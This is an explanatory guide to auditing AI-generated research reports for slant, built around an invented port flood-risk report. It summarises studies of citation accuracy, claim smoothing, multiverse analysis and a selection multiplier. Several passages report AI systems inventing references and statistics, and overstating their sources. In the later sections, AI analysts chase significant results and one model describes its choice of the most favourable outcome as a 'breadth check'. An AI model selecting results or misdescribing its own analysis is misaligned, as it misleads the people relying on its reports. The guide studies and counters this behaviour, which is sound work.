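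| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 0.77 | 0.63–1.01 | −3.4 |

The figure falls inside the likely range only in the top row, and even there it is near the low end. The invented report's "expected rise" is therefore a low estimate for a best case that the report never mentions. That best case assumes emissions cuts starting in 2020, which did not happen.

The score isn't a probability, because the IPCC's likely range doesn't specify how quickly likelihood declines outside it. The score also depends on a global average, so an auditor with a good local projection should use that instead. The IPCC projects that about two-thirds of the world's coastline will see a rise within 20% of the global average, or roughly 0.45–0.67 m under SSP2-4.5. The two figures must also start from the same date. If the port report had measured from 2026, the auditor would first have to subtract from the IPCC figure the roughly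 0.08 m of rise that had already happened.

The measure should be applied only to claims about what will probably happen. A port might sensibly build for 1 m because flooding a terminal costs far more than raising a wall. The 1 m figure isn't an overstatement as long as the report describes it as a safety margin.

### Counting omissions

To check for omissions, the auditor lists the considerations that are material under the standard and counts how many the report covers. The OECD's *Managing Climate Risks, Facing up to Losses and Damages* is a useful starting point because it separates four sources of uncertainty: emissions, the climate's response, natural variability, and social and economic development. The list below leaves out social and economic development because the port's question is about water levels.

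| Consideration | Effect on apparent risk | In the invented report? |
|---|---|---|
| Likely range under intermediate emissions | Raises | No |
| Larger rise under higher emissions | Raises | No |
| Rise approaching 2 m if ice sheets become unstable | Raises | No |
| Continued rise after 2100 | Raises | No |
| More frequent extreme water levels | Raises | Yes |
| Lowest old scenarios no longer match actual emissions | Raises | No |
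| Highest old scenario now considered implausible | Lowers | Yes |
| Port can raise its defences in stages | Lowers | Yes |

The invented report is incomplete, covering only three of eight considerations. More importantly, its omissions are one-sided, since it covers both of the reassuring points but only one of the six worrying ones. Comparing these two rates is fairer than counting the worrying omissions, because the list contains more worrying points to begin with.

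This pattern could still be due to chance. There are 56 ways to choose three items from eight, and six of them include both reassuring ones, so a random choice would look this one-sided about 11% of the time. An omission count on a short list is therefore only supporting evidence of bias.

The list is also easy to manipulate. An auditor who expects understatement could split one worrying point into three and merge the reassuring ones. It helps to have a second person, preferably one with different expectations, edit the list before either marks the report. The items should be relevant to the decision. The rise after 2100 belongs on this list because the port will probably want to keep using the site after the terminal's working life ends.

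Omission counts show only whether a report mentions a point. One-sidedness scores measure the balance of what the report does say, so they belong with the check of its individual claims.

### Comparing the strength of wording

The auditor also needs to compare how firmly the report and the standard state the same finding. The second column below comes from the invented port report.

| Standard | Invented report | Change |
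|---|---|---|
| Sea level will virtually certainly keep rising this century | "Sea levels may continue to rise." | Weaker warning |
| Humans were very likely the main driver of the rise since at least 1971 | "Several factors contribute to sea-level change." | Weaker warning |
| At more than half of tide gauges, once-a-century extremes will occur at least yearly by 2100 (high confidence) | "Extreme tides could become somewhat more common." | Weaker warning |
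| Emissions as high as SSP5-8.5 are implausible, which is a subjective judgement | "Scientists have ruled out severe sea-level rise." | Stronger reassurance |

"May" is particularly unhelpful here because it fits a 1% chance as well as a 99% one. Some writers hedge everything, and softening all four statements would make a report vague but not slanted. The invented report, however, softens the three warnings and strengthens the one reassurance, which is much harder to explain as a matter of style.

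For a longer report, the auditor can number the confidence levels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high), rate the report's wording on the same scale, and average the differences. A negative average means the report is less confident than the standard. Averaging warnings and reassurances separately keeps them from cancelling each other out. The numbers are only a rough guide, since the step from low to medium confidence may not equal the step from high to very high, and two people may rate the same sentence differently.

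Language models have been poor at recognising the IPCC's confidence levels, which limits their use for this job. The standard test is *ClimateX*, a collection of 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's latest reports. The researchers removed the confidence level that originally ended each sentence in brackets, then asked models to restore it for 300 of the sentences. Guessing among the four levels would score 25%. GPT-4 reached 47% in 2023, and three people without climate expertise averaged 36%.

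Later models did only slightly better from memory. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025) tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.5-preview, and the best score was 51%. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, got 48.7% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models still overrated low- and medium-confidence statements. Part of that is unavoidable, because a wrong answer about a low-confidence statement can only be too high. But nearly every model's ratings were also too high on average across the whole test.

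Giving a model a larger reasoning budget didn't reliably improve its score. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7% with no extra reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with a larger budget, and 41.7% with the maximum.

Web search sharply raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to the right evidence. But the test sentences are online, word for word, with the answer in brackets at the end, so the model may have simply found them and copied the labels. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model could judge the strength of evidence for a claim the IPCC hasn't rated.

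All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better. For now, it makes sense to have a model with web search find the IPCC sentence that matches each claim, and have a person read the confidence level in the original and compare it with the report's wording.

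## Checking each claim against its sources

Comparing the invented port report with the IPCC's findings tests its main conclusions. The rest of the report depends on documents that the AI system found, and the auditor has to open them to check it. A 40-page report contains hundreds of claims, so the auditor randomly selects 40 of those relevant to flood risk.

Checking even 40 claims could take nearly seven hours, judging by *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), in which graduate students took about 10 minutes to classify each sentence from an AI system's reports. Rasheed and colleagues argue that this checking is now the bottleneck, since a system can write a report in minutes and leave the reader to work out which passage supports which sentence. They want systems to link every key claim to the specific evidence for it. A log of searches and page visits doesn't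 record why a passage supports a claim, though some practitioners argue that such logs are enough. Until links between claims and evidence are common, the auditor has to reconstruct them by hand.

### Splitting the report into claims

One sentence often contains several claims. Suppose the port report includes the sentence, "Because local sea level has risen slowly since 1960, the quay will remain high enough until 2100." A tide-gauge study could confirm the slow rise but contain nothing about the quay or the year 2100. The auditor should therefore list the past rise and the future height of the quay as separate claims, and check whether the second follows from the first.

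Each claim on the auditor's list has to keep its qualifiers. If the report predicts less than half a metre of sea-level rise "under low emissions" and the list drops those three words, the auditor will be judging a claim that isn't in the report.

Many reports put a single citation at the end of a paragraph, so it can be unclear which claims the citation covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that applies such a citation to all the preceding uncited sentences in the passage. A stricter rule would apply it only to the last sentence and count the others as uncited. Both rules are defensible, but they give different scores, so the auditor should pick one before starting.

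### Confirming that the sources exist

Some citations point to pages that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and deep research systems and found that 5–18% didn't work, depending on the system. To separate dead pages from invented ones, they looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all the links tested were broken and had no saved copy, so they were probably invented. Rao and colleagues call these rates conservative, but a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would also count as invented, which pushes the figures up.

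An auditor should try a broken link in an ordinary browser before drawing conclusions, because publishers' websites often block automated checkers. Searching for the title also helps, in case the system garbled the address of a real paper. The problem is easy to prevent. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking their own links, the share of confirmed broken links fell below 1%. Several invented links in a recent report suggest that nobody ran this check.

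A model can answer questions well and still invent its references. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real questions from users of a climate chatbot, and leading climate scientists finalised a marking guide for each question. The best models' answers matched or beat those that PhD-level researchers had put together with help from a weaker model. But the models invented 10–25% of their references, with OpenAI's o3 at the top of that range. They had no web search and had to produce web addresses from memory, so a deep research system should do better.

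A real source can also be irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026) checked the citations in twenty literature surveys written by InternAgent-1.5 against CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications. Only five were invented, but about 40% of the real ones came from unrelated fields. The paper presents a competing business research system, so its developers had an interest in making InternAgent-1.5 look bad, though anyone can repeat this kind of check.

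### Reading the passage

The auditor then finds the relevant passage and gives the claim one of four marks. The claims and passages below are invented.

| Mark | Claim in the port report | Passage in the cited source |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "The tide gauge has operated since 1931." | "Records begin in 1931." |
| Partly supported | "Raising quays in stages saves ports money." | Staged work saved money at two river ports |
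| Not supported | "Storm surges here are getting weaker." | An explanation of how surges form, with no trend |
| Contradicted | "The flood gates have never failed." | "The gates failed to close in 1987." |

If a paywall or dead link keeps the auditor from reading the passage, the auditor should record the claim as unchecked rather than unsupported. For the overall score, the auditor counts a claim as supported only if a source backs all of it.

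A link can open to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim citing it. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models, including 11 leading commercial ones. For those 11, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but only 39–77% of cited claims passed a check against the page's content. Their pass-or-fail score doesn't separate claims that the page contradicts from claims it never mentions. A human auditor should distinguish them, because a contradiction means that the correct information was in a document the report cites.

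A long list of sources doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. Part of the drop may also have another cause, since longer research might produce more specific claims, which are harder to support.

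A claim that fails this check may still be true. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked deep research systems to survey topics that experts had already surveyed. With OpenAI's system, 78.9% of cited claims matched their sources, while 95.8% of uncited claims were correct. The figures for Gemini were 72.9% and 92.2%. A cited claim had to match one particular page, whereas an uited one only had to agree with what two AI models could find on the web, so the gap doesn't mean that adding a citation makes a claim less reliable.

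Huebscher and colleagues noticed that when their AI judge had the scientists' marking guide, it often gave high scores to correct statements with no reference. Without the guide, it was stricter about ignoring them. A human auditor with enough expertise to know that a claim is true could easily make the same mistake.

### DeepTRACE and its two tables

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this procedure. It splits an answer into statements and builds two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation table records which sources each statement cites, and the support table records which sources back it, cited or not. The example below combines both tables for four claims from the invented port report.

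| Claim | IPCC sea-level chapter | Tide-gauge study | Engineering guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground under the port is stable | – | Cited, supports | – |
| Local sea level has risen since 1960 | – | Supports | Cited |
| The port can raise its defences in stages | – | – | Cited, supports |
| The expected rise by 2100 is 0.30 m | Cited | – | – |

*Citation accuracy* is the share of citations that point to a supporting source, here two of four, or 50%. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of supporting links that the report cites, here two of three. The share of *unsupported claims*, which no listed source backs, is one in four, because nothing in the list supports the 0.30 m figure. The claim about past sea level has the wrong citation, but it doesn't count as unsupported because another listed source backs it.

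Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public search and deep research tools in August 2025. Of these, 135 were research questions from experts and 168 were debate questions. The table gives the results for the deep research tools.

| System | One-sided answers to debate questions | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
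| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against, so a single sentence of counterargument was enough to avoid the label. The wording of the questions also favored one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" GPT-5 sometimes gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, agreeing with the wording of each, which looks like sycophancy. But when the evidence settles a question, a one-sided answer may be correct, and marking it down would reward false balance.

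Some of these numbers need to be treated with caution. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and at 58% accuracy, three or four of those citations were correct. But the program classed only about seven of the 30 statements as relevant to the question. If 97.5% of those were unsupported, only about one answer in six contained a relevant statement that was supported. Both percentages can be right only if nearly all the correct citations belonged to statements that the program had classed as irrelevant.

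GPT-5 has the same score, 87.5%, for the relevance of its statements, the thoroughness of its citations and the share of its sources that were necessary, which may be a copying error. The text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, but the table gives 50.3%. The paper's headline range of 40–80% uses the lower figure. About 15% of web pages were unreadable, so some statements may have looked unsupported only because the program couldn't open the right page. The AI judge that filled in the support table agreed only moderately with human checkers.

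In 2026, Onweller and colleagues also found that working citations from newer models often fail to support their claims, so this broad finding doesn't depend on these details. The two sets of figures don't show a trend, though, because the questions and judges were different.

### Where errors enter

Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source deep research systems, each of which divides the work among several AI agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and a coordinating agent called the orchestrator assembles the final report. Information can get distorted as it passes from one agent to the next.

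To find where an error began, Hirsch and colleagues compared the faulty sentence in the final report with the material the orchestrator had received. If the orchestrator hadn't introduced the error, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the material and repeated the comparison. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports started with the orchestrator. In the other two systems, the share was 52.6% for MS-Agent and 100% for TrajectoryKit.

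Only 31% of the sampled sentences from AI-Q's orchestrator contained a mistake, compared with 71% of those from its researcher agents, so the orchestrator is still not the least reliable agent. The method may partly explain the orchestrator's share of the errors, because it works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the figure's citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator.

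About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator involved citations, such as leaving out a reference that came with a researcher's note. A human editor could repair many of these. The other 30% were statements that the orchestrator's material didn't support. Most of the errors by TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, were of this more serious kind, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources.

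Combining documents seems to be the riskiest step. Of AI-Q's excerpts from single pages, 3.8% had a problem, compared with 62% of the sampled sentences in its summaries of several pages. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the excerpts instead of the researchers' notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the improvement could be partly due to chance. Still, a sentence in the port report that draws on several studies deserves a closer look than one that quotes a single study.

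### Which way the port report's errors lean

Of the 40 claims in the invented port report, 32 have a citation, and the cited source supports 24 of those. Citation accuracy is 24 ÷ 32, or 75%. Of the other 16 claims, eight cite a source that doesn't support them and eight have no citation. The auditor searches the report's other sources and finds support for six of these 16. The remaining ten, a quarter of all the claims, have no support in any of the report's sources.

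A careless system could easily produce these numbers, so the auditor tests for slant by checking whether each of the ten unsupported claims understates or overstates the flood risk. The auditor finds that nine of them understate it.

Suppose an auditor finds ten errors in a report, and nine of them understate the risk. If the errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, each would be like a coin toss. Ten tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes, of which ten have exactly nine heads and one has ten, so the chance of nine or more heads is 11/1,024, or about 1%. An auditor who would have been just as concerned by nine errors that overstated the risk should double that to about 2%. Either way, carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation. A report with a 6–4 split would be just as inaccurate, but its errors would be no real evidence of slant.

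The errors may not be independent, however. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, one agent's mistake could pass through the others into the final report. If one bad note can produce several false claims, the port report's nine reassuring errors might come from three notes and the alarming one from a fourth. The auditor would then have four coin tosses instead of ten, and chance alone would make three or more of the four reassuring 5/16 of the time, or 31%. False claims that share a source or a number should therefore count as one error.

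Errors are also not necessarily equally likely to fall on either side. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that AI systems tend to state conclusions more firmly than their sources do. If a report's conclusion is that the risk is low, overstating it makes the risk look even lower, even if the same system would overstate an alarming conclusion just as readily. If each error had a 70% chance of falling on the reassuring side for this reason, at least nine out of ten would do so about 15% of the time. The port authority would still have a slanted report, but the cause could be general overconfidence rather than anything specific to climate.

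The person who marks the direction of each claim shouldn't know which claims failed the source check, since that could influence the marking. The test also needs at least six errors, because with five or fewer, all of them could lean the same way by chance more than 5% of the time, counting both directions. A report with three unsupported claims could therefore be slanted without this test detecting it.

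### A report can be fully supported and still selective

Suppose the port report accurately cited three studies of harbours where storm surges have weakened, and left out ten studies of harbours where they have strengthened. The auditor would mark all three claims as supported, and citation accuracy would be 100%.

Singha Roy and colleagues measured a related problem they call *smoothing*, in which a conclusion has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent collected supporting passages from the cited documents, and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

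Singha Roy and colleagues treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. Such scores were common even in recent models. The share was 23–32% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research, depending on the question set. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags.

Some smoothed conclusions combined findings that were individually sound. One report claimed that three techniques used together would keep a large AI model fast. Each technique had reduced the computing required in some settings, but none of the cited sources had tested them together. A flood report could similarly turn separate findings about a sea wall and a set of pumps into an untested claim about the two combined.

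Models may smooth conclusions partly because they don't read most of their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Both relied mainly on the short extracts that search tools return, which can easily leave out a study's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

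This method searches only the documents a report cites, so it can't detect the ten missing harbour studies either. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring the share of conflicts between sources that a report discloses, but they count only conflicts among the sources the system retrieved. Retrieval leaves a lot of room for selection. In the tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's system cited about 10 references per report and Gemini's about 32, while the expert surveys averaged 153. Each system found less than 4% of the experts' references. A short report doesn't need 153 references, but a selection of ten could be very unrepresentative. The omission count covers part of this gap, because its list of considerations doesn't depend on what the report cites.

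Checking citations also can't verify results the system calculated itself. The port report's estimate of how fast the local sea is rising comes from the system's own analysis of the tide-gauge record. No outside source contains that number, and the bibliography wouldn't show whether the system had tried other calculations first.

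## Re-running the analysis to see whether the result was selected

According to the invented port report, the sea at the port has risen by 1.4 mm a year since 1960. If the AI system supplied its code, the auditor can run it and get 1.4 again, which rules out a copying error but little else. The code would still give 1.4 if the system had tried thirty calculations and reported only the lowest result.

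To check whether a result was selected, an auditor has to change something before re-running the analysis. The auditor can keep the data and vary the analysis, which shows where the reported figure falls among the alternatives. The auditor can also keep the AI analyst and its instructions and vary the data, which shows whether the analyst's choice of analysis depends on the result. Researchers published a detailed method for each approach in 2026.

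### Specification curves

Steegen and colleagues proposed *multiverse analysis* in 2016. The analyst lists the reasonable ways to process the raw data and repeats the analysis for each one. Simonsohn and colleagues described the *specification curve* in 2020. To make one, the analyst also varies the statistical model, then plots all the estimates from lowest to highest above a chart of the choices behind each one.

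For the port's tide-gauge record, the auditor might list four choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| First year | 1931, 1945 or 1960 |
| Readings since 2016, when the port replaced the gauge | Keep or drop |
| Air pressure, which pushes the water up or down | Correct for it or ignore it |
| Data points | Monthly or yearly averages |

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. Suppose their trends run from 1.4 to 2.3 mm a year, with a median of 1.9. The reported trend of 1.4 is then the lowest of the 24, and the chart under the curve shows that the lowest estimates all leave out the readings since 2016.

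A single choice often explains most of the difference between results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents measure how trading in a stock fund had changed over ten years. Whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in the estimates of trading volume.

Listing and running every combination by hand is slow, and whoever writes the list can bias it. Gao and Xiao divide the work among four agents. The first lists the choices that a published paper left open. The second removes invalid options and picks the appropriate statistical test before any agent has produced an estimate. The third runs everything that remains, and the fourth checks what the third did.

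They applied this to ten papers from a management journal, for tens of dollars per paper. Most conclusions kept their direction, but many lost statistical significance. In one paper, 95% of the valid specifications agreed with the published direction, but only 3% were also significant. Much of that loss came from a stricter test, used because the second agent judged that the original test treated related observations as too independent. In five of the ten papers, the researchers had explicitly told readers that a result was robust, but their own data didn't support this.

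Results like these are easy to misuse in a report about risk. An author who wanted to play down a trend could write that it was significant in only 3% of specifications, and leave out that 95% of them showed a trend in the same direction.

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies a similar procedure to 324 papers, with stricter limits on what the agents can see. The agents that rebuild and review the data may not estimate the effect being studied, and no agent may read a published critique of the paper it is analysing. An auditor who suspects a particular answer could use the same rules, because an agent can't pick specifications based on results it hasn't seen.

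### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

The 24 specifications show that 1.4 is low, but not how unusual such a low figure would be among the analyses that competent people might actually run. Miao and colleagues express this as a single number, the m-value. Let D be the data, t the reported result, and A an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones, with T(D, A) as its result. Then:

m = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t] }

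m is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of defensible analyses with a result at least as low as the reported one and the share with a result at least as high. The doubling is needed because a surprisingly high result would have been as suspicious as a surprisingly low one. If an analyst picked a defensible analysis at random, m would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it would be below 0.05 only 5% of the time.

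The m-value measures how unusual the result is among different analyses of the same dataset. It has a similar form to a p-value, which measures how unusual the data would be for one fixed analysis.

Nobody can list every defensible analysis, so Miao and colleagues use AI agents to draw a sample of them. They call the procedure *Agentic Bootstrap*, and it has four steps:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one with no stated belief. The opposing personas are there to explore analyses that a neutral analyst might never try.
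2. Several agents with each persona analyse the same data. The system logs every specification they run, including those they would never have reported.
3. Reviewer agents check the specifications, repair what they can and discard any with a serious error.
4. The auditor compares the reported result with all the results that remain.

To test whether immigration affects support for welfare, 60 agents ran more than 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 survived. The whole set cost about $100 and can be used to check any number of claims about the same question and data.

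The middle 95% of the results had z-scores from −5.3 to 2.9, so an analyst could have defended either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of effect sizes spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. A reader who saw only one analysis would therefore have badly underestimated the uncertainty.

Miao and colleagues then compared 897 estimates by 42 human teams with this distribution. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01, whereas random picks would give 5% and 1%. The excess was greater among statistically significant estimates, where 40% of the human teams' estimates had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. The outlying anti-immigration estimate of −0.35 had an m-value of 0.03, which means about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave an estimate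 at least as negative.

Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting by the human teams. That's plausible, but people may also use methods that agents don't. About a fifth of the human estimates came from types of model that no agent had used, and Gao and Xiao found that their AI analysts explored a narrower range of choices than human teams do. An ordinary human analysis can look extreme when compared with such a narrow set.

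### The m-value of the port's trend

Suppose the auditor runs 15 agents on the port's tide-gauge record. Five have a persona that expects a fast rise, five have one that expects little change, and five are neutral. They log 450 specifications, 400 pass review, and 6 of the 400 give a trend of 1.4 mm a year or less. Nearly all the others are higher, so the low side is the smaller share:

m = 2 × 6/400 = 0.03

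Another set of agents would give a slightly different number. With a share of s = 6/400 = 0.015 and K = 400 specifications, the standard error is:

2 × √(s(1 − s)/K) = 2 × √(0.015 × 0.985/400) ≈ 0.012

A rough 95% interval is 0.03 ± 0.024, or 0.006 to 0.054. The auditor can say that the reported trend is unusually low, but can't be sure that its m-value is below 0.05.

Even that is a little optimistic, because the formula treats the 400 specifications as independent when each agent builds on its own earlier work. The formula would be about right if the six low trends came from six different agents. But if they all came from one agent, the standard error would be about 0.029, almost as large as the m-value. Miao and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole runs instead of single specifications.

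Only one of the 24 specifications on the auditor's own list has a trend as low as 1.4, so the same formula gives a different value there, 2 × 1/24, or about 0.08. The list counts every combination of choices once, while the agents ran some combinations much more often than others, and few agents dropped the readings since 2016. Neither weighting is obviously right, so it would be a mistake to treat 0.05 as a pass mark. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to plot these analyses, quotes a similar warning from Steegen and colleagues that a multiverse analysis produces no single summary value and implies no threshold for robustness.

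The auditor can learn more from what the six low analyses have in common. Suppose all six start in 1960 and drop the readings since 2016, on the grounds that the new gauge might read differently from the old one. The auditor can ask the port's engineers whether they compared the two. If the two gauges give the same readings, the port report discarded the most recent years for no good reason. If the new gauge reads 3 cm too high, the six analyses may be right and most of the other 394 wrong.

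An extreme result can be the correct one. If agents had copied the coastal studies that placed the sea too low, an analysis that used measured sea levels would have looked like an outlier.

### What can change an m-value

The m-value depends on which analysts are simulated. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could produce more negative estimates, which would make a previously unusual negative result look ordinary even though neither the result nor the data had changed. Someone defending a slanted report could add such a persona on purpose, so the auditor should choose the personas before seeing any results.

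Personas may also have less effect on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts and found a similar gap between opposing personas with Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, however, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. Alizadeh and colleagues also used newer models than Miao and colleagues did, so model age now looks more likely to explain why those two studies' results conflict.

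Gunsilius and colleagues also found mistakes in the data file that Miao and colleagues had shared, including respondents assigned to the wrong country, but correcting them barely changed the results. They noticed that the original paper gives the gap in z-scores as 5.7 in its text but 4.2 in one of its figures.

If agents ignore their personas, they will probably run much the same analyses, and the set will be narrower than the auditor intended. It's worth checking that the personas produced different specifications before relying on the m-value.

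The agents' instructions can also narrow the set. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that Miao and colleagues listed seven kinds of choice for their agents to vary. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents more general instructions, and about a third of the 1,120 decisions they recovered didn't fit their predefined categories. At least one of those decisions changed a conclusion.

The agents also need to work separately, because fifteen agents that had read each other's work would be little better than one. In trial runs without isolated workspaces, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied each other's outputs. When Gao and Xiao later showed agents the five top-rated reports, the estimates moved much closer together, mostly through imitation.

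Switching to another company's agent has a smaller effect but can matter for results near the threshold. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set of analyses with Codex, 93% of the human estimates stayed on the same side of 0.05. The other 7%, about 63 estimates, crossed it, which is a lot when only about 121 were below 0.05 originally.

The reviewer matters too, because it decides which analyses count as defensible. A stricter reviewer might remove the six low trends at the port, or remove many of the others, which would make 1.4 look less unusual.

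Bertran and colleagues tried a narrower test that avoids some of these problems. They gave AI analysts the method one human team had documented, and allowed changes only where the analysts thought them justified. The estimates clustered around the team's original one, so whatever the team had left out of its description made little difference. An auditor could do the same with the method described in the port report. This would show whether unstated details drive the result, but not whether the stated method was a fair choice.

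### Replaying the AI analyst

A low m-value shows that a result is unusual, but not that the analyst chose the analysis because of its result. Gunsilius and colleagues test for such selection directly by giving the same AI analyst the same task many times with different data.

Four AI agents analysed 100 simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect, after being told that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant finding between 54% and 98% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

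| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Share of these whose opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 35% |

The prompt encouraged the agents to explore, and they could choose from nine outcomes, two follow-up dates and many possible subgroups. The reported p-values were not adjusted for that search.

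Many of the agents corrected for the number of tests they had run, but none applied the correction to the p-value they returned as the main finding. Their counts were also unreliable. In another task, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsets of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. A correction based on such a count can make a real finding nonsignificant or leave a false one significant.

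### The selection multiplier

Gunsilius and colleagues replace the agent's count with a measurement of its behaviour. The *selection multiplier*, λ, is how much more often an AI analyst picks an analysis when its result looks favourable than it does overall. If u is the reported p-value:

λ = Pr(picked | p ≤ u) ÷ Pr(picked)

When the result has no influence on the choice, λ is 1. When the analyst prefers favourable results, λ is greater than 1.

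Readers see an analysis only if the analyst picked it. They therefore need to know how often a p-value this low would occur *among the datasets on which the analyst picks this analysis*. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

Pr(p ≤ u | picked) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(picked | p ≤ u) ÷ Pr(picked)

If there is no real effect, a valid p-value is at most u with probability u. The other two terms are λ, so:

corrected p = u × λ

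Suppose the invented port report also describes a trial in which the port texted flood warnings to a random half of 2,000 local businesses. The AI analyst concludes that the warnings reduced losses, with p = 0.03. If the selection multiplier is 2, the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

To estimate the multiplier, the auditor draws many random subsamples of, say, 200 businesses, with no business appearing twice in the same subsample. The auditor runs the report's code on each subsample and sorts the subsamples into a favourable group, with p-values of 0.03 or less, and an unfavourable group with the rest. The auditor then restarts the AI analyst with its original prompt on 100 subsamples from each group and counts how often it picks the same analysis as the report.

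Suppose the analyst picks this analysis on 33 of the 100 favourable subsamples and 16 of the 100 unfavourable ones. In 1,000 trials where the warnings have no effect, this analysis would give a p-value of 0.03 or less about 30 times. The analyst would pick it in 33% of those 30 trials, or about 10, and in 16% of the other 970, or about 155. Readers would therefore see this analysis about 165 times, and its p-value would be 0.03 or less in about 10 of them, a proportion of about 0.06. The multiplier is 2, which is 33% divided by the 16.5% overall rate at which the analyst picks this analysis.

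With only 100 replays in each group, the corrected p-value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.09, so a real audit would need more replays. The replays are the slowest part of the process. In some of the experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code took to run.

The replayed data also have to look genuine. In early experiments, the documentation still gave the original sample size, and the agents spent part of their time trying to explain the mismatch. Gunsilius and colleagues avoid repeating any person or business within a subsample because an agent might notice the duplicates and change its analysis.

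### How well the correction works

The correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings in the simulated trials from 98% to 5.1%. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave the model data from three published studies, after reshuffling or inventing the treatments so that there was no effect to find. The correction reduced the rate on these data from 97.1% to 5.9%.

The typical multiplier in the simulated trials was 19, far above the 2 in the port example. The agent picked its original analysis again in 10% of the favourable subsamples and in only 0.3% of the others. With a multiplier of 19, a p-value must be below about 0.0026 to stay significant after correction.

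The correction also misses some real effects. When the simulated programme had a moderate effect, the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. A corrected p-value above 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that an effect is absent, and someone could misuse the method to dismiss a real climate impact. The method also failed to give an estimate in 19 of 99 simulated trials with no effect, because none of the 640 replays picked the original analysis.

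The method can detect selection even when an agent describes it as something else. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna look for a compelling finding in the immigration data. The model compared six outcomes and chose the one with the clearest negative estimate, but described the comparison in its log as a "breadth check". The multiplier was 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The finding was still significant, so evidence of selection doesn't necessarily mean a result is false.

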